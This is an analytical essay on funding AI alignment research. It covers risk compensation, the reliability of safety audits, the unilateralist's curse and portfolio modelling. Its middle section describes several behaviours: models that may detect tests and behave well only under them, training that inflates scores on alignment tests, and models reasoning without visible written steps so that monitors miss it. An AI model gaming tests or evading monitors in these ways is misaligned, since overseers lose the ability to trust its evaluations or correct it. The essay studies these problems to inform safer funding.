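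If a developer overrates an audit but keeps to its own risk limit, publishing the audit's true miss rate would stop it from unknowingly exceeding that limit. Publication wouldn't stop a developer that knowingly uses the safety gains from a sound audit to take more risk, so somebody would have to change the limit or the incentives behind it. A company's own limit may also be too high for everyone else, since the company earns the profits from a release but would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

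Competition can make risk compensation severe enough to reverse the benefit of safety research. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft study of technology races between countries, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) built a formal game to find out when this happens. Two rivals compete to be the first to gain a lasting advantage from a risky technology. In each round, a rival can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Both learn over time, and a rival that fully masters the technology can use it without risk. The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, and each gets −1 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity, or how much each rival hates to lose. It lies between 0 and 1, so both would rather lose than have a disaster.

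Stafford and colleagues illustrate the game with numbers. An attempt with the weaker version has a 45 percent chance of winning, a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 percent chance of achieving nothing. An attempt with the powerful version has only a 5 percent chance of achieving nothing, and safety research can change its chance of causing a disaster. Each rival has a 25 percent chance of learning more in each round. In one case, two rivals are level with each other, one step short of full mastery, with enmity of 0.3.

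If the powerful version has a 22 percent chance of disaster, a rival that sticks with the weaker version can expect a payoff of −0.224. Switching to the powerful version while the other rival holds back would bring −0.234, which is slightly worse, so both hold back. Then safety research lowers the 22 percent to 18. Switching now brings −0.194, so each rival has a reason to switch. When both do, each can expect only −0.311, and the chance that the race ends in disaster more than doubles. With enmity of 0.6, the same research helps:

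| Enmity | Chance of disaster in the whole race, before the research | After the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.6 | 23.1% | 18.9% |

The more hostile rivals were already using the powerful version, so making it safer could only reduce the danger. The less hostile rivals had been holding back, and a modest safety improvement was enough to make them start using it, which left them in more danger than before. They would have ended up safer than at the start if research had brought the powerful version's chance of disaster below about 8 percent.

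Stafford and colleagues prove that this pattern occurs between evenly matched rivals if the weaker version works moderately well and its own risk is low enough. Their computations suggest that it also occurs when one rival is ahead. They find the same pattern with more than two rivals, and when a disaster harms only the country that causes it. But rivals in the game can respond to better safety only by using more dangerous versions, not by doing research faster. They also know every probability exactly, which real developers do not. An overrated safety tool could presumably lead rivals to switch to the powerful version without making it any safer.

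The game models countries, whereas AI companies answer to customers and courts as well as to competitors. Whether it applies to companies depends largely on whether they are already restraining their development. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. A partial safety advance could therefore undo some existing restraint. If companies were already reckless, a funder would have less reason to worry about risk compensation, because there would be less restraint to undo.

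Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to reduce the danger substantially. Another option is to make a weaker version of the technology safer, which gives rivals a reason to prefer it. The second option is easier for a foundation to use because nobody has to judge when a secret result is good enough to publish.

### What levees show about risk compensation

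Something similar happens along rivers. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so the land behind it looks safe and people build there. A flood too large for the levee then destroys much more than it would have before. The geographer Gilbert White argued in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that relying on engineering works had encouraged Americans to settle on flood plains. Researchers now call this pattern the levee effect.

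In New Orleans, for example, the federal government justified a new system of levees after a hurricane in 1965 mostly by the new development they would make possible. That development accounted for 79 percent of the expected benefits, and protecting existing property for only 21 percent, according to *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (Burby, 2006). Planners therefore intended much of the building that followed, and many of the defenses failed when Katrina struck in 2005.

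Data from a single city can't show how many people would have moved there without a levee, and governments may build levees where they already expect growth. *Do Floods Have Permanent Effects?* (Husby et al., 2014) addresses this by comparing population growth across Dutch municipalities before and after the North Sea flood of 1953. The flood reduced growth only briefly. The Delta Works, the program of dams and barriers that followed, had a lasting positive effect on it, so more people came to live in flood-prone areas.

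Other evidence is weaker. *Nighttime Light Data Reveal How Flood Protection Shapes Human Proximity to Rivers* (Mård et al., 2018) used satellite images of lights at night to track how near people lived to rivers before and after major floods. People tended to move farther away after a damaging flood in countries with little flood protection, but the distance didn't change significantly in well-protected countries. This suggests that protection encourages people to stay, but the study didn't find that people in well-protected countries moved closer.

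A strong levee effect doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of a levee. Suppose a levee protects $10 million of property and cuts the yearly chance of a flood from one in ten to one in a hundred. The average loss falls from $1 million a year to $100,000. It returns to $1 million only if the property behind the levee grows tenfold, to $100 million. But the loss then comes as a $100 million disaster about once a century instead of a $10 million flood about once a decade. That is worse for anyone who cares more about avoiding a catastrophe than about the average loss, as most funders of alignment research do.

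The Dutch result makes risk compensation a serious possibility for AI but provides little evidence about how large the effect would be. Flood engineers can use decades of measurements to estimate how often a river will rise above a levee, but no one can make a comparable estimate of how often an AI audit will fail.

### How far to trust safety assessments of AI

Evidence from 2026 suggests that safety assessments of leading AI models have often reached reasonable conclusions by weak arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought the rating was probably right, but they attributed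 the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

An assurance that depends on a model's limited abilities stops holding as those abilities grow. Anyone who reads only the headline, that outside experts agreed the risk was low, could easily apply it to the next model. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept their conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

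METR had met the same problem in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too crude to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research.

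A weak method that keeps giving the right answer can be more dangerous than one that fails early, because people come to trust it. An assessment may also create false confidence by combining several arguments that share a flaw. Anthropic's August report uses four arguments to conclude that severe misalignment throughout a model, of a kind the company doesn't know about, is "very unlikely", though individually two of them support only "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

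Moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. In the invented example, passing a second audit as good as the first would reduce the risk from 11.6 percent to 6.5 percent if the two audits' errors were independent. If the second audit made exactly the same errors as the first, the risk would stay at 11.6 percent. A model that can tell when people are testing it might behave well in all the tests. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how well its alignment tests would work on a model that noticed them.

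Training can also spoil a test. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of improving the behavior of older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior in a test built on fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training it directly on cases like those in the test also improved its score on the test, but it didn't improve the results of separate audits. An outsider who saw only the test would have thought that both methods had worked. As Cotra points out, this is a general difficulty with the alignment scores that companies publish, because outsiders can't tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests. (Scores that rise with a model's general ability have a similar weakness.)

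The outlook for interpretability is most directly relevant to the foundation's disputed project. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and toward tools that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). To monitor its deployed models, Anthropic already uses tools that translate their internal activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense.

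These tools matter more because an easier method, monitoring a model's written reasoning, is becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A monitor that caught nine in ten faults in testing could therefore catch far fewer a year later, without any change to the monitor. A developer that still relied on the old figure would be in the same position as the developer in the audit example.

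One reason to fund interpretability research is that better tools could replace a safeguard that is becoming less effective. But if developers rely on these tools as their main defense too early, the research will have contributed to the danger it was meant to reduce.

Publishing more evidence would help outsiders judge such tools. Cotra wants independent evaluators to share as much of the data behind their conclusions as possible, so that other scientists can check the evaluators as well as the companies. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how difficult this can be. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers.

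The concern about capability spillover is legitimate, but hiding evidence because of it makes false confidence harder to correct. Readers had to take a good deal on trust, even though METR said that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. METR's judgment also differed somewhat from Anthropic's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

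### Why an imperfect test can still be worth having

Defenders of safety testing can reply that imperfect tests still catch faults, and that a developer without a test might release its system anyway. The audit in the example flags half of the 20 unsafe systems. If the developer would otherwise have released all 100 systems, the audit cuts the number of unsafe releases from 20 to 10, even though the developer badly overrates it.

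Whether the audit helps therefore depends on what the developer would do without it. Let p be the chance that the developer would release a system without an audit, whether or not the system is safe. Assume that with the audit it releases every system that passes and none that fails:

- unsafe releases without the audit = 20 × p
- unsafe releases with the audit = 20 × 0.5 = 10

The audit reduces the number of unsafe releases if p is greater than the share of unsafe systems that the audit passes, which here is 50 percent. An audit that passed only 10 percent of them would reduce unsafe releases at all but the most cautious companies. Counting only unsafe releases leaves out the benefits of safe systems that a very cautious developer would never have released without an audit, and the loss from the four safe systems that the audit wrongly fails.

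Given commercial pressure, p is probably often high, which favors testing. But an audit prevents nothing if the developer releases systems that fail it. Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reprints, includes Anthropic's decision to abandon its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their training after the incidents of 2026, so evidence of danger can still change what companies do. A failed audit can also lead to repairs if the developer fixes the underlying fault rather than training the system until it passes.

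A foundation can make an audit grant more likely to reduce risk by also funding an independent measurement of the audit's miss rate and requiring publication of the result. If everyone knew that the audit passed half of all unsafe systems, a developer with a 5 percent limit would not treat a pass as sufficient reason to release a system. A developer that would otherwise have released everything could still use the audit to stop half of its unsafe systems.

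## How funders screen for harm now, and what happens when they decide separately

Funders of alignment research already try to avoid paying for harmful projects. Some have written rules that exclude certain kinds of proposals, and others leave the decision to their staff. Each funder controls only its own money, so a team whose project is rejected by one funder as too dangerous can apply to another.

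### Exclusions, scores and judgment

The US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for research on safe AI systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), excluded work that increases safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. For example, a team could apply to teach a medical model to recognize scans unlike any it had seen in training, but not to make the model safer just by making it more accurate.

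This exclusion makes it harder to present general progress as safety work, but it doesn't cover the side effects of actual safety work. The foundation's disputed interpretability project would qualify because its tools would improve safety directly, even if they also helped engineers train stronger models. Human feedback training would probably have qualified for the same reason.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) does try to screen out grants with a high enough chance of serious harm, according to its *Our grantmaking process*. Its managers are particularly concerned about work that could speed up AI significantly and work that could easily contribute to "safety-washing" of dangerous systems. The foundation's advisers raised the same two worries. One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can add their own scores, and the fund approves the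 grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

A fund that averages its managers' scores can approve a project that one of them expects to do harm. If four managers give a project +5, +5, +5 and −2, the average is 3.25 and the project passes, while a project that all four rate at +2 fails. Averaging suits a fund looking for rare, large successes, but the manager who gave the −2 may know something the others don't, so the fund should find out the reason for that score before it pays.

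The Long-Term Future Fund relied more on individual judgment. It made over 820 grants worth almost $35 million between 2017 and August 2026, when it announced it was closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund mostly wanted decisions made by people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded. One of its grantmakers, speaking personally, told a prospective donor that nobody could promise the fund did more good than harm. The grantmaker doubted that any attempt to improve the long-term future could have more than a 60 or 70 percent chance of turning out well, and thought advancing capabilities more than safety was the most obvious way to fail. The fund had also not tracked well which past grants had done harm, which makes it hard for anyone to improve their judgment.

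As the grantmaker pointed out, grants often rest on the same view of the world. This makes a fund less able to rely on its good grants to outweigh the bad ones. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants, each with a 60 percent chance of doing one unit of good and a 40 percent chance of doing one unit of harm. If the grants are independent, the chance that the harm exceeds the good is only about 2 percent. If they all depend on a single belief that has a 60 percent chance of being true, there is a 40 percent chance that every one of them does harm.

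Other recent calls put less emphasis on harm. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million across 21 research areas and listed the ones its staff preferred. Staff favored practical uses of interpretability, while attempts to design more transparent models from scratch had to meet a high bar. The general instructions set no separate test for capability spillover, so any check for it depended on the criteria for each area and the staff who read the proposals.

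EA Funds, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund for early-stage projects. The launch announcement promises money that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure", and predicts that most grants will return little or nothing while an occasional success makes up for the rest. The announcement doesn't mention a screen for harm, though the managers may apply one. The ARM Fund also compares itself to a venture capital firm, but notes that an investor's worst result is often a return of zero, whereas a bad grant can do harm.

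### A questionnaire for researchers

A funder could also ask applicants to look for the harm themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, published a questionnaire that researchers can fill in about their own papers. They call it an x-risk sheet, after existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. It has 15 questions. The first eight are about how the work would reduce risk, including which failures it would prevent and whether commercial pressure would discourage companies from using it. The next six are about capabilities:

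9. How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
10. How might it speed up capabilities or bring an existential risk closer?
11. Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
12. Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning or planning?
13. In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in question?
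14. Does it improve safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities?

Researchers write out answers to questions 9 and 10 and tick a box for each of the next four that applies. The last question is for anything else. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive.

Question 10 requires researchers to argue against their own work. In a sample answer for a paper on teaching game-playing software to behave morally, the researchers disclose that they modified a popular programming library to make GPT-2, an early language model, produce text more efficiently. They consider the effect small because other tools already offered similar gains. A sample answer about anomaly detection, which means spotting unusual inputs and behavior, says the technique could help totalitarian governments stay in power.

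*Representation Engineering* (2023), a later paper, uses question 10 to describe false confidence. It presents methods for finding concepts such as honesty inside a language model and adjusting them to change the model's behavior. The paper aims to make deceptive alignment less likely, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. It argues that the work wouldn't broadly improve capabilities, since it only nudges the behavior of an existing model. But it also acknowledges that people might worry less about deception as a result, which "may encourage AI developers or countries to race more intensely". A funder who checked only for capability spillover would have missed this form of risk compensation.

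Hendrycks worked on that paper too, so it doesn't show how candid other applicants would be. Applicants for funding have good reason to name a small, remote harm and leave out a large one. The questionnaire also has no scoring system, so a funder still has to decide how much a frank answer should count against a project. If funders penalized candor, applicants would soon learn to hide their doubts. It would be safer for funders to have an outside reviewer answer question 10 separately and then compare the two answers.

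Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend that researchers measure both how much a method improves its safety goal and whether it improves something that tracks general ability, such as accuracy at classifying images. Existing image models show that this can work. The more accurate ones tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improve detection without making the model much more accurate. Such a test can catch a direct gain in performance, but not an insight that another team will use two years later.

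They considered the objection that safety work might create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models earlier. In 2022, they replied that many companies had no credible safety effort, so this was mainly a danger to guard against in the future. That reply is less convincing now that leading companies publish risk reports and outsiders review them.

### Whether missing a good project is better than backing a bad one

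A funder who can't tell whether a project is harmful might turn it down. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, gives an argument for this kind of caution. Worley expects AGI to lead either to enormous benefits or to catastrophe, with little in between. If researchers reject an alignment method that would have worked, the benefits arrive later, but if they trust one that doesn't work, they may build a system that causes the catastrophe. Because the second mistake is so much worse, Worley argues that researchers should accept many more of the first kind to avoid it.

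Worley applies the argument to philosophical assumptions. Suppose designers build an AI system on the belief that objective moral facts exist, and the system settles conflicts between people by following a rule it mistakes for one of those facts. It could override what everyone involved wants. Worley prefers a system that leaves the question open, even though this may be a much less direct route to an aligned AI if moral facts exist.

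The same reasoning gives a simple test for grants. Let q be the chance that a project is good, B the loss from missing a good project and H the loss from backing a bad one. Funding it is better than rejecting it if

q × B > (1 − q) × H, or equivalently q > H / (B + H)

If funding a bad project is as harmful as rejecting a good one, a project needs to be more than 50 percent likely to be good. If funding a bad project is ten times as harmful, it needs to be more than 91 percent likely. The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker doubted that any project could exceed 60 or 70 percent. By that estimate, a funder who thought funding a bad project was at least two and a half times as harmful as rejecting a good one would have to reject everything.

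Worley's argument therefore depends on H being much larger than B, which assumes that doing nothing is fairly safe. Doing nothing would be fairly safe if developers waited for a reliable alignment method before building AGI, because missing a good project would then only delay the benefits. But companies aren't waiting, and if one of them is going to build a dangerous system anyway, missing the project that would have made it safe could lead to the same catastrophe as trusting a bad one.

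Rejecting a good project also does less harm if others can take its place. Suppose several teams are trying to solve a problem before AGI arrives, each with an independent 30 percent chance of success. With ten teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97.2 percent, and dropping one team lowers it to 96.0 percent. With two teams, dropping one lowers the chance from 51 percent to 30 percent. A funder can therefore be strict about the tenth interpretability proposal, but should be slower to reject the only team working on a neglected problem.

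Funding a method is also different from relying on it. When a project is known to have failed, the funder has usually only wasted money. Worley's warning applies most strongly when a developer decides whether to trust the result. The foundation could therefore fund research on AI audits fairly generously and still demand strong evidence before it endorses one. Demanding that evidence doesn't help with capability spillover, which can occur even if nobody trusts the project's safety claims.

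### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful funders can back too many harmful projects if each decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe situations in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Members who think it harmful hold back, and the one with the most favorable opinion goes ahead. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, for example, and in 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so, thinking that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

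The same thing can happen when any one funder can pay for a whole project. Let V be the project's true value to the world, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each funder sees this value with a random error and pays if the estimate comes out above zero. Suppose V is −1 and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of estimates will then fall within one unit of the truth. A funder backs the project only if its error is greater than +1, which happens with probability p = 0.159. For N funders,

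chance that at least one pays = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Number of funders | Chance that someone funds the harmful project |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

On average the funders estimate the project's value correctly, but only the highest estimate determines whether it goes ahead, and the highest of ten estimates is usually too high. This happens even though no funder in the example is selfish, careless or biased toward action. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

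Some funding arrangements deliberately let one enthusiast decide. Manifund gives budgets to individual experts, who "can make grants solo". It argues that this encourages more speculative grants and avoids the problems of review by committee, though it can veto a grant. On Lightcone Commons, a funding platform launched in 2026, each funder pays for what it values most, and funders who want the same project split the cost. The first round is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and the ARM Fund is among the participants. Averaging its managers' scores protects the ARM Fund from a single overoptimistic manager, but another funder on the platform can still pay for a project that the ARM Fund considers harmful.

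The model exaggerates the problem for projects too expensive for most funders, since few can fund them alone. Harm is also less serious if a funder can undo it, but a foundation that stops paying a research team can't withdraw findings the team has already published.

### Sharing the decision

The simplest remedy is for funders to compare evidence before they decide. One funder may know, for example, that an applicant's last tool ended up in a commercial product. But sharing takes time, the evidence may itself be dangerous to spread, and well-informed people can still disagree. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a principle of conformity, under which members of a group become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

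A funder can follow it without communicating with the others by asking what the project would probably be worth if every other funder had reviewed and rejected it, because only then does its own decision make a difference. The answer will be lower than the funder's first estimate, so the funder should approve the project only if that first estimate is more than barely positive. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that when the true values of projects are also spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two funders and 1 for four. The funder therefore needs a rough idea of how many others could pay for the project.

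Funders who are willing to coordinate can vote, average their estimates or require a second funder to agree. They can also give everyone a veto. For five funders with the same errors as before, these rules would treat a harmful project and an equally valuable good one as follows:

| Rule | Project worth −1 gets funded | Project worth +1 gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| Any funder can pay | 58% | 99.99% |
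| Any funder can pay if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| At least two must approve | 18% | 99.7% |
| A majority must approve | 3% | 97% |
| The average estimate must be above zero | 1.3% | 99% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 42% |

Requiring a second approval removes about two-thirds of the risk from the harmful project and almost never blocks the good one. It is probably the easiest rule to adopt, since a funder has to persuade only one colleague elsewhere. Averaging funders' estimates does best across both kinds of project, but funders have to disclose honest estimates and accept the result. They can still believe the group is wrong, an approach Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

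In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the following year, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines for resuming the work.

These remedies are weaker if the funders make the same mistakes. Suppose they all consult one expert, whose error accounts for half of the variance in their estimates. The chance that at least one of the five funds the harmful project falls from 58 percent to 41 percent, because they disagree less often. But the chance that their average estimate is wrongly positive rises from 1.3 percent to about 10 percent. Shared mistakes are a realistic worry in a small field. Funders on Lightcone Commons can choose evaluators to make decisions for them, and several funders who choose the same evaluator add little independent judgment.

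Somebody also has to decide who gets a vote. If only organizations able to fund a project can vote, the group leaves out people who considered such work too dangerous and never built the expertise to support it, as well as the public, who would bear most of the harm. A funder that intends to pay regardless of the result would influence everyone else's decisions without limiting its own.

### When one veto blocks good work

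The curse also works in reverse when any funder can block a project. With five such funders, the most pessimistic one decides, and a project worth +1 gets blocked 58 percent of the time, as often as a project worth −1 goes ahead when each of them can fund it alone. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that all the others support.

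A single dominant funder can have much the same effect without a formal veto, because projects it rejects may have no other source of funding. A commenter on *issues with centralised grantmaking* agreed that the curse was a reason to avoid having many separate funders, but pointed out that it has to be weighed against the good projects a central funder would miss. It isn't obvious which loss is larger. The loss from missed projects could be considerable in alignment research, where a few organizations provide much of the money.

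Deferring to the majority would also have stopped some people whom many now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone rebels better than their failures. They add that earlier generations were often too deferential, so a bias toward acting alone may have offset that deference. This defense of acting alone is less convincing for researchers, because modern science rewards originality.

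The Long-Term Future Fund was the first to pay for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were skeptical of communicating technical work this way. The ARM Fund, which shares some managers with it, counts this among the best of those early grants and reports that the videos have reached hundreds of thousands of new people. The managers are judging their own decision, but a majority vote of funders could easily have prevented the grant.

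Another funder's refusal is a strong reason to hold back only if that funder expects the project to do harm. A funder who thinks a video will spread dangerous ideas is predicting harm, but one who thinks it will attract few viewers is predicting only a small benefit. Before the foundation pays for the disputed interpretability project, it could ask other funders to estimate separately how likely the project is to do harm and how serious that harm would be. The foundation could then distinguish funders who object to the project from those who declined because their budget had run out.

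## Turning the funding choice into a model

Suppose the other funders reply, and their estimates of the harm differ as widely as those of the foundation's own advisers. Only some of these differences will affect the budget. To find out which, the foundation has to write down how it thinks a grant leads to a result. That account is a model, which can be a computer simulation with hundreds of equations or a table small enough to check by hand.

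### The four lists

The RAND researchers who defined deep uncertainty begin by sorting what they know about a decision into four lists, each with its own letter:

- X (exogenous uncertainties): things the decision-maker can't control that may determine how a plan turns out.
- L (levers): the actions available, which the decision-maker can combine into plans.
- R (relationships): the ways in which uncertainties and actions together produce results.
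- M (measures): the standards by which people judge those results.

Planners call this the XLRM framework. RAND used it to study how the world could keep growing richer in the 21st century without ruining the environment. The uncertainties included the rate of economic growth and how quickly innovation would cut the pollution from each unit of output. The levers were policies to speed up those cuts, the relationships were the equations of a simulation called Wonderland, and the measures included income, lifespan and environmental quality. The team added entries during the analysis and kept a line among the uncertainties for "potential surprises".

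The foundation's lists might look like this:

| List | Entries for alignment funding |
|---|---|
| X | Time until advanced AI; size of capability spillover; share of unsafe systems that audits detect; how developers respond to safer methods and to audit results |
| L | Money for each project; rules on what a team may publish, and when |
| R | How spillover shortens the time left for research; how a missed fault leads to a release; how competition turns a safety gain into extra risk |
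| M | Probability of a catastrophe; when it would happen |

Each future assigns a value to every entry on the first list. Some entries, such as spillover, are hard to place because they are partly outside the foundation's control and partly a result of its publication rules. It would be cleaner to list how much competitors could learn from a published result as the uncertainty, and use the relationships to calculate the spillover under each rule.

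The first list could always be longer, so the foundation needs a test for what to leave out. In the talk slides *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, Cotton-Barratt suggests that an uncertainty the funder can't change matters only if the answer would change what work the funder wants done. Whether advanced AI is 5 or 50 years away passes this test, because a 25-year theory project is useless in the first case and may be ideal in the second.

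In his slides, Cotton-Barratt sets three conditions for things a funder might try to change: the funder can affect them significantly, they significantly affect the chance of a good outcome, and "we know what direction is good". He considers the amount of well-directed safety work a good target and the arrival date of AI a bad one. A project fails the third condition if we don't know whether it raises or lowers risk, however large its effect.

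Cotton-Barratt also gives a formula for comparing work aimed at two different situations:

ratio of value = ratio of odds × ratio of leverage

Leverage is how much difference the work would make if that situation came about. Suppose that AI in 5 years is half as likely as AI in 50, but a grant aimed at the early date would have six times the leverage of one aimed at the later date. The early-date grant is then worth three times as much. Advisers who can't agree on the odds can use the formula in reverse to find the odds at which the two grants are equally good. Here, the early-date grant is better if the early date is more than a sixth as likely as the later one, and the advisers may well agree on whether it is.

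### Writing down the relationships

The relationships are the hardest list to fill in, and two models from 2026 show what entries could look like. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, imagines a regulator that arranges cooperation between AI companies, charges them a fee and spends the money on alignment research. Some of that research leaks into capabilities. If the leak is large enough, each extra dollar does net harm. A much simpler version of the relationship is

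net benefit per dollar = (1 − ρ) × a − ρ × k

where ρ is the share that leaks, a is the good done by a dollar of pure safety work and k is the harm done by a leaked dollar. The benefit falls to zero at ρ = a / (a + k). If a leaked dollar does three times as much harm as a safety dollar does good, that happens at 25 percent, so two advisers who put the leak at 20 and 30 percent would disagree about whether to fund the work at all.

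Kapelko proposes measuring ρ with the correlation Ren and colleagues calculated between safety benchmarks and general capability, but that correlation doesn't measure spillover.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how timing affects danger. Danger builds up with every month that a powerful system is in use and with every step up in capability, however long the step takes. Suppose a company takes 24 months instead of 18 to get from one level of AI to another. It faces the monthly danger for six more months, and the danger from the steps stays the same unless safety researchers use the extra time to reduce it. Under these assumptions, slowing down helps only if researchers learn fast enough to make up for the longer exposure. Two advisers could therefore agree that a project will bring AI forward by six months and still disagree about whether that is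 bad.

When advisers disagree about a relationship in the model, the foundation can write down both versions and test every portfolio under each. RAND recommends this, although it is harder to automate than changing a number.

### Three projects and three futures

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the foundation has narrowed its dozen proposals to three. Project A is a new training method that makes models follow instructions more reliably. Project B is an auditing tool like the one the disputed interpretability team wants to build. Project C is theoretical work with little spillover.

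Suppose also that the advisers have boiled their first list down to three futures. In one, safety tests work and competition between developers is mild. In another, developers are racing. In the last, AI systems have faults that stay hidden from the tests. The table gives each project's payoff if it receives the whole $10 million:

| Project | Tests work, mild competition | Race | Hidden faults |
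|---|---|---|---|
| A: training method | +12 | −3 | 0 |
| B: auditing tool | +6 | +4 | −7 |
| C: theory | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Each unit of payoff represents the same small reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, and a negative payoff means that the project makes a catastrophe more likely. The numbers are fictional, but each has a rationale. The training method reduces risk a lot when developers can check its results and have time to use it carefully. In a race, they use it to build stronger models sooner. If there are hidden faults, the method fixes the visible problems but not the serious ones, so it neither raises nor lowers the risk.

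The auditing tool still does some good in a race, because it stops a few releases that hurried developers would otherwise make. When faults stay hidden, it passes unsafe systems and developers trust the result. The theory project never achieves much, but it is most valuable when tests are unreliable.

Payoffs grow in proportion to money. If a, b and c are the shares of the budget that go to each project, then in any future

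portfolio payoff = a × (A's payoff) + b × (B's payoff) + c × (C's payoff)

This rule simplifies the arithmetic but ignores diminishing returns, which real projects usually have because a team hires its best candidates first. If effects grew with the square root of spending, half the budget would produce 71 percent of a project's effect. An even split between A and B would then produce 12.7 units in the first future, more than either project could produce alone. But harm might grow the same way. With hidden faults, half the budget would then cause 71 percent of B's damage, a loss of 4.9 units instead of 3.5. The loss could be larger in practice, because a single published paper may be enough to give competitors the idea.

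The value of one project can also depend on whether another is funded. A good audit might be the only way to find out whether the training method has worked, in which case funding both would be worth more than the sum of their separate values. Other projects can make each other less likely to succeed by competing for the same few researchers. The table also omits the timing of a catastrophe, the other measure on the foundation's list.

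### When spreading the money helps

The natural response to such a table is to fund a bit of everything. Here is how several portfolios would do:

| Portfolio | Tests work, mild competition | Race | Hidden faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 12 | −3 | 0 |
| Half A, half B | 9 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| A third to each | 6.3 | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| 30% A, 70% C | 4.3 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| 30% A, 10% B, 60% C | 4.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

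Splitting the money between A and B works well in a race, where B's gain more than covers A's loss. When faults stay hidden, A has no effect, so it can't offset B's loss. The total loss is half what it would be if B received all the money, the same as if the foundation had given B $5 million and kept the other $5 million in the bank.

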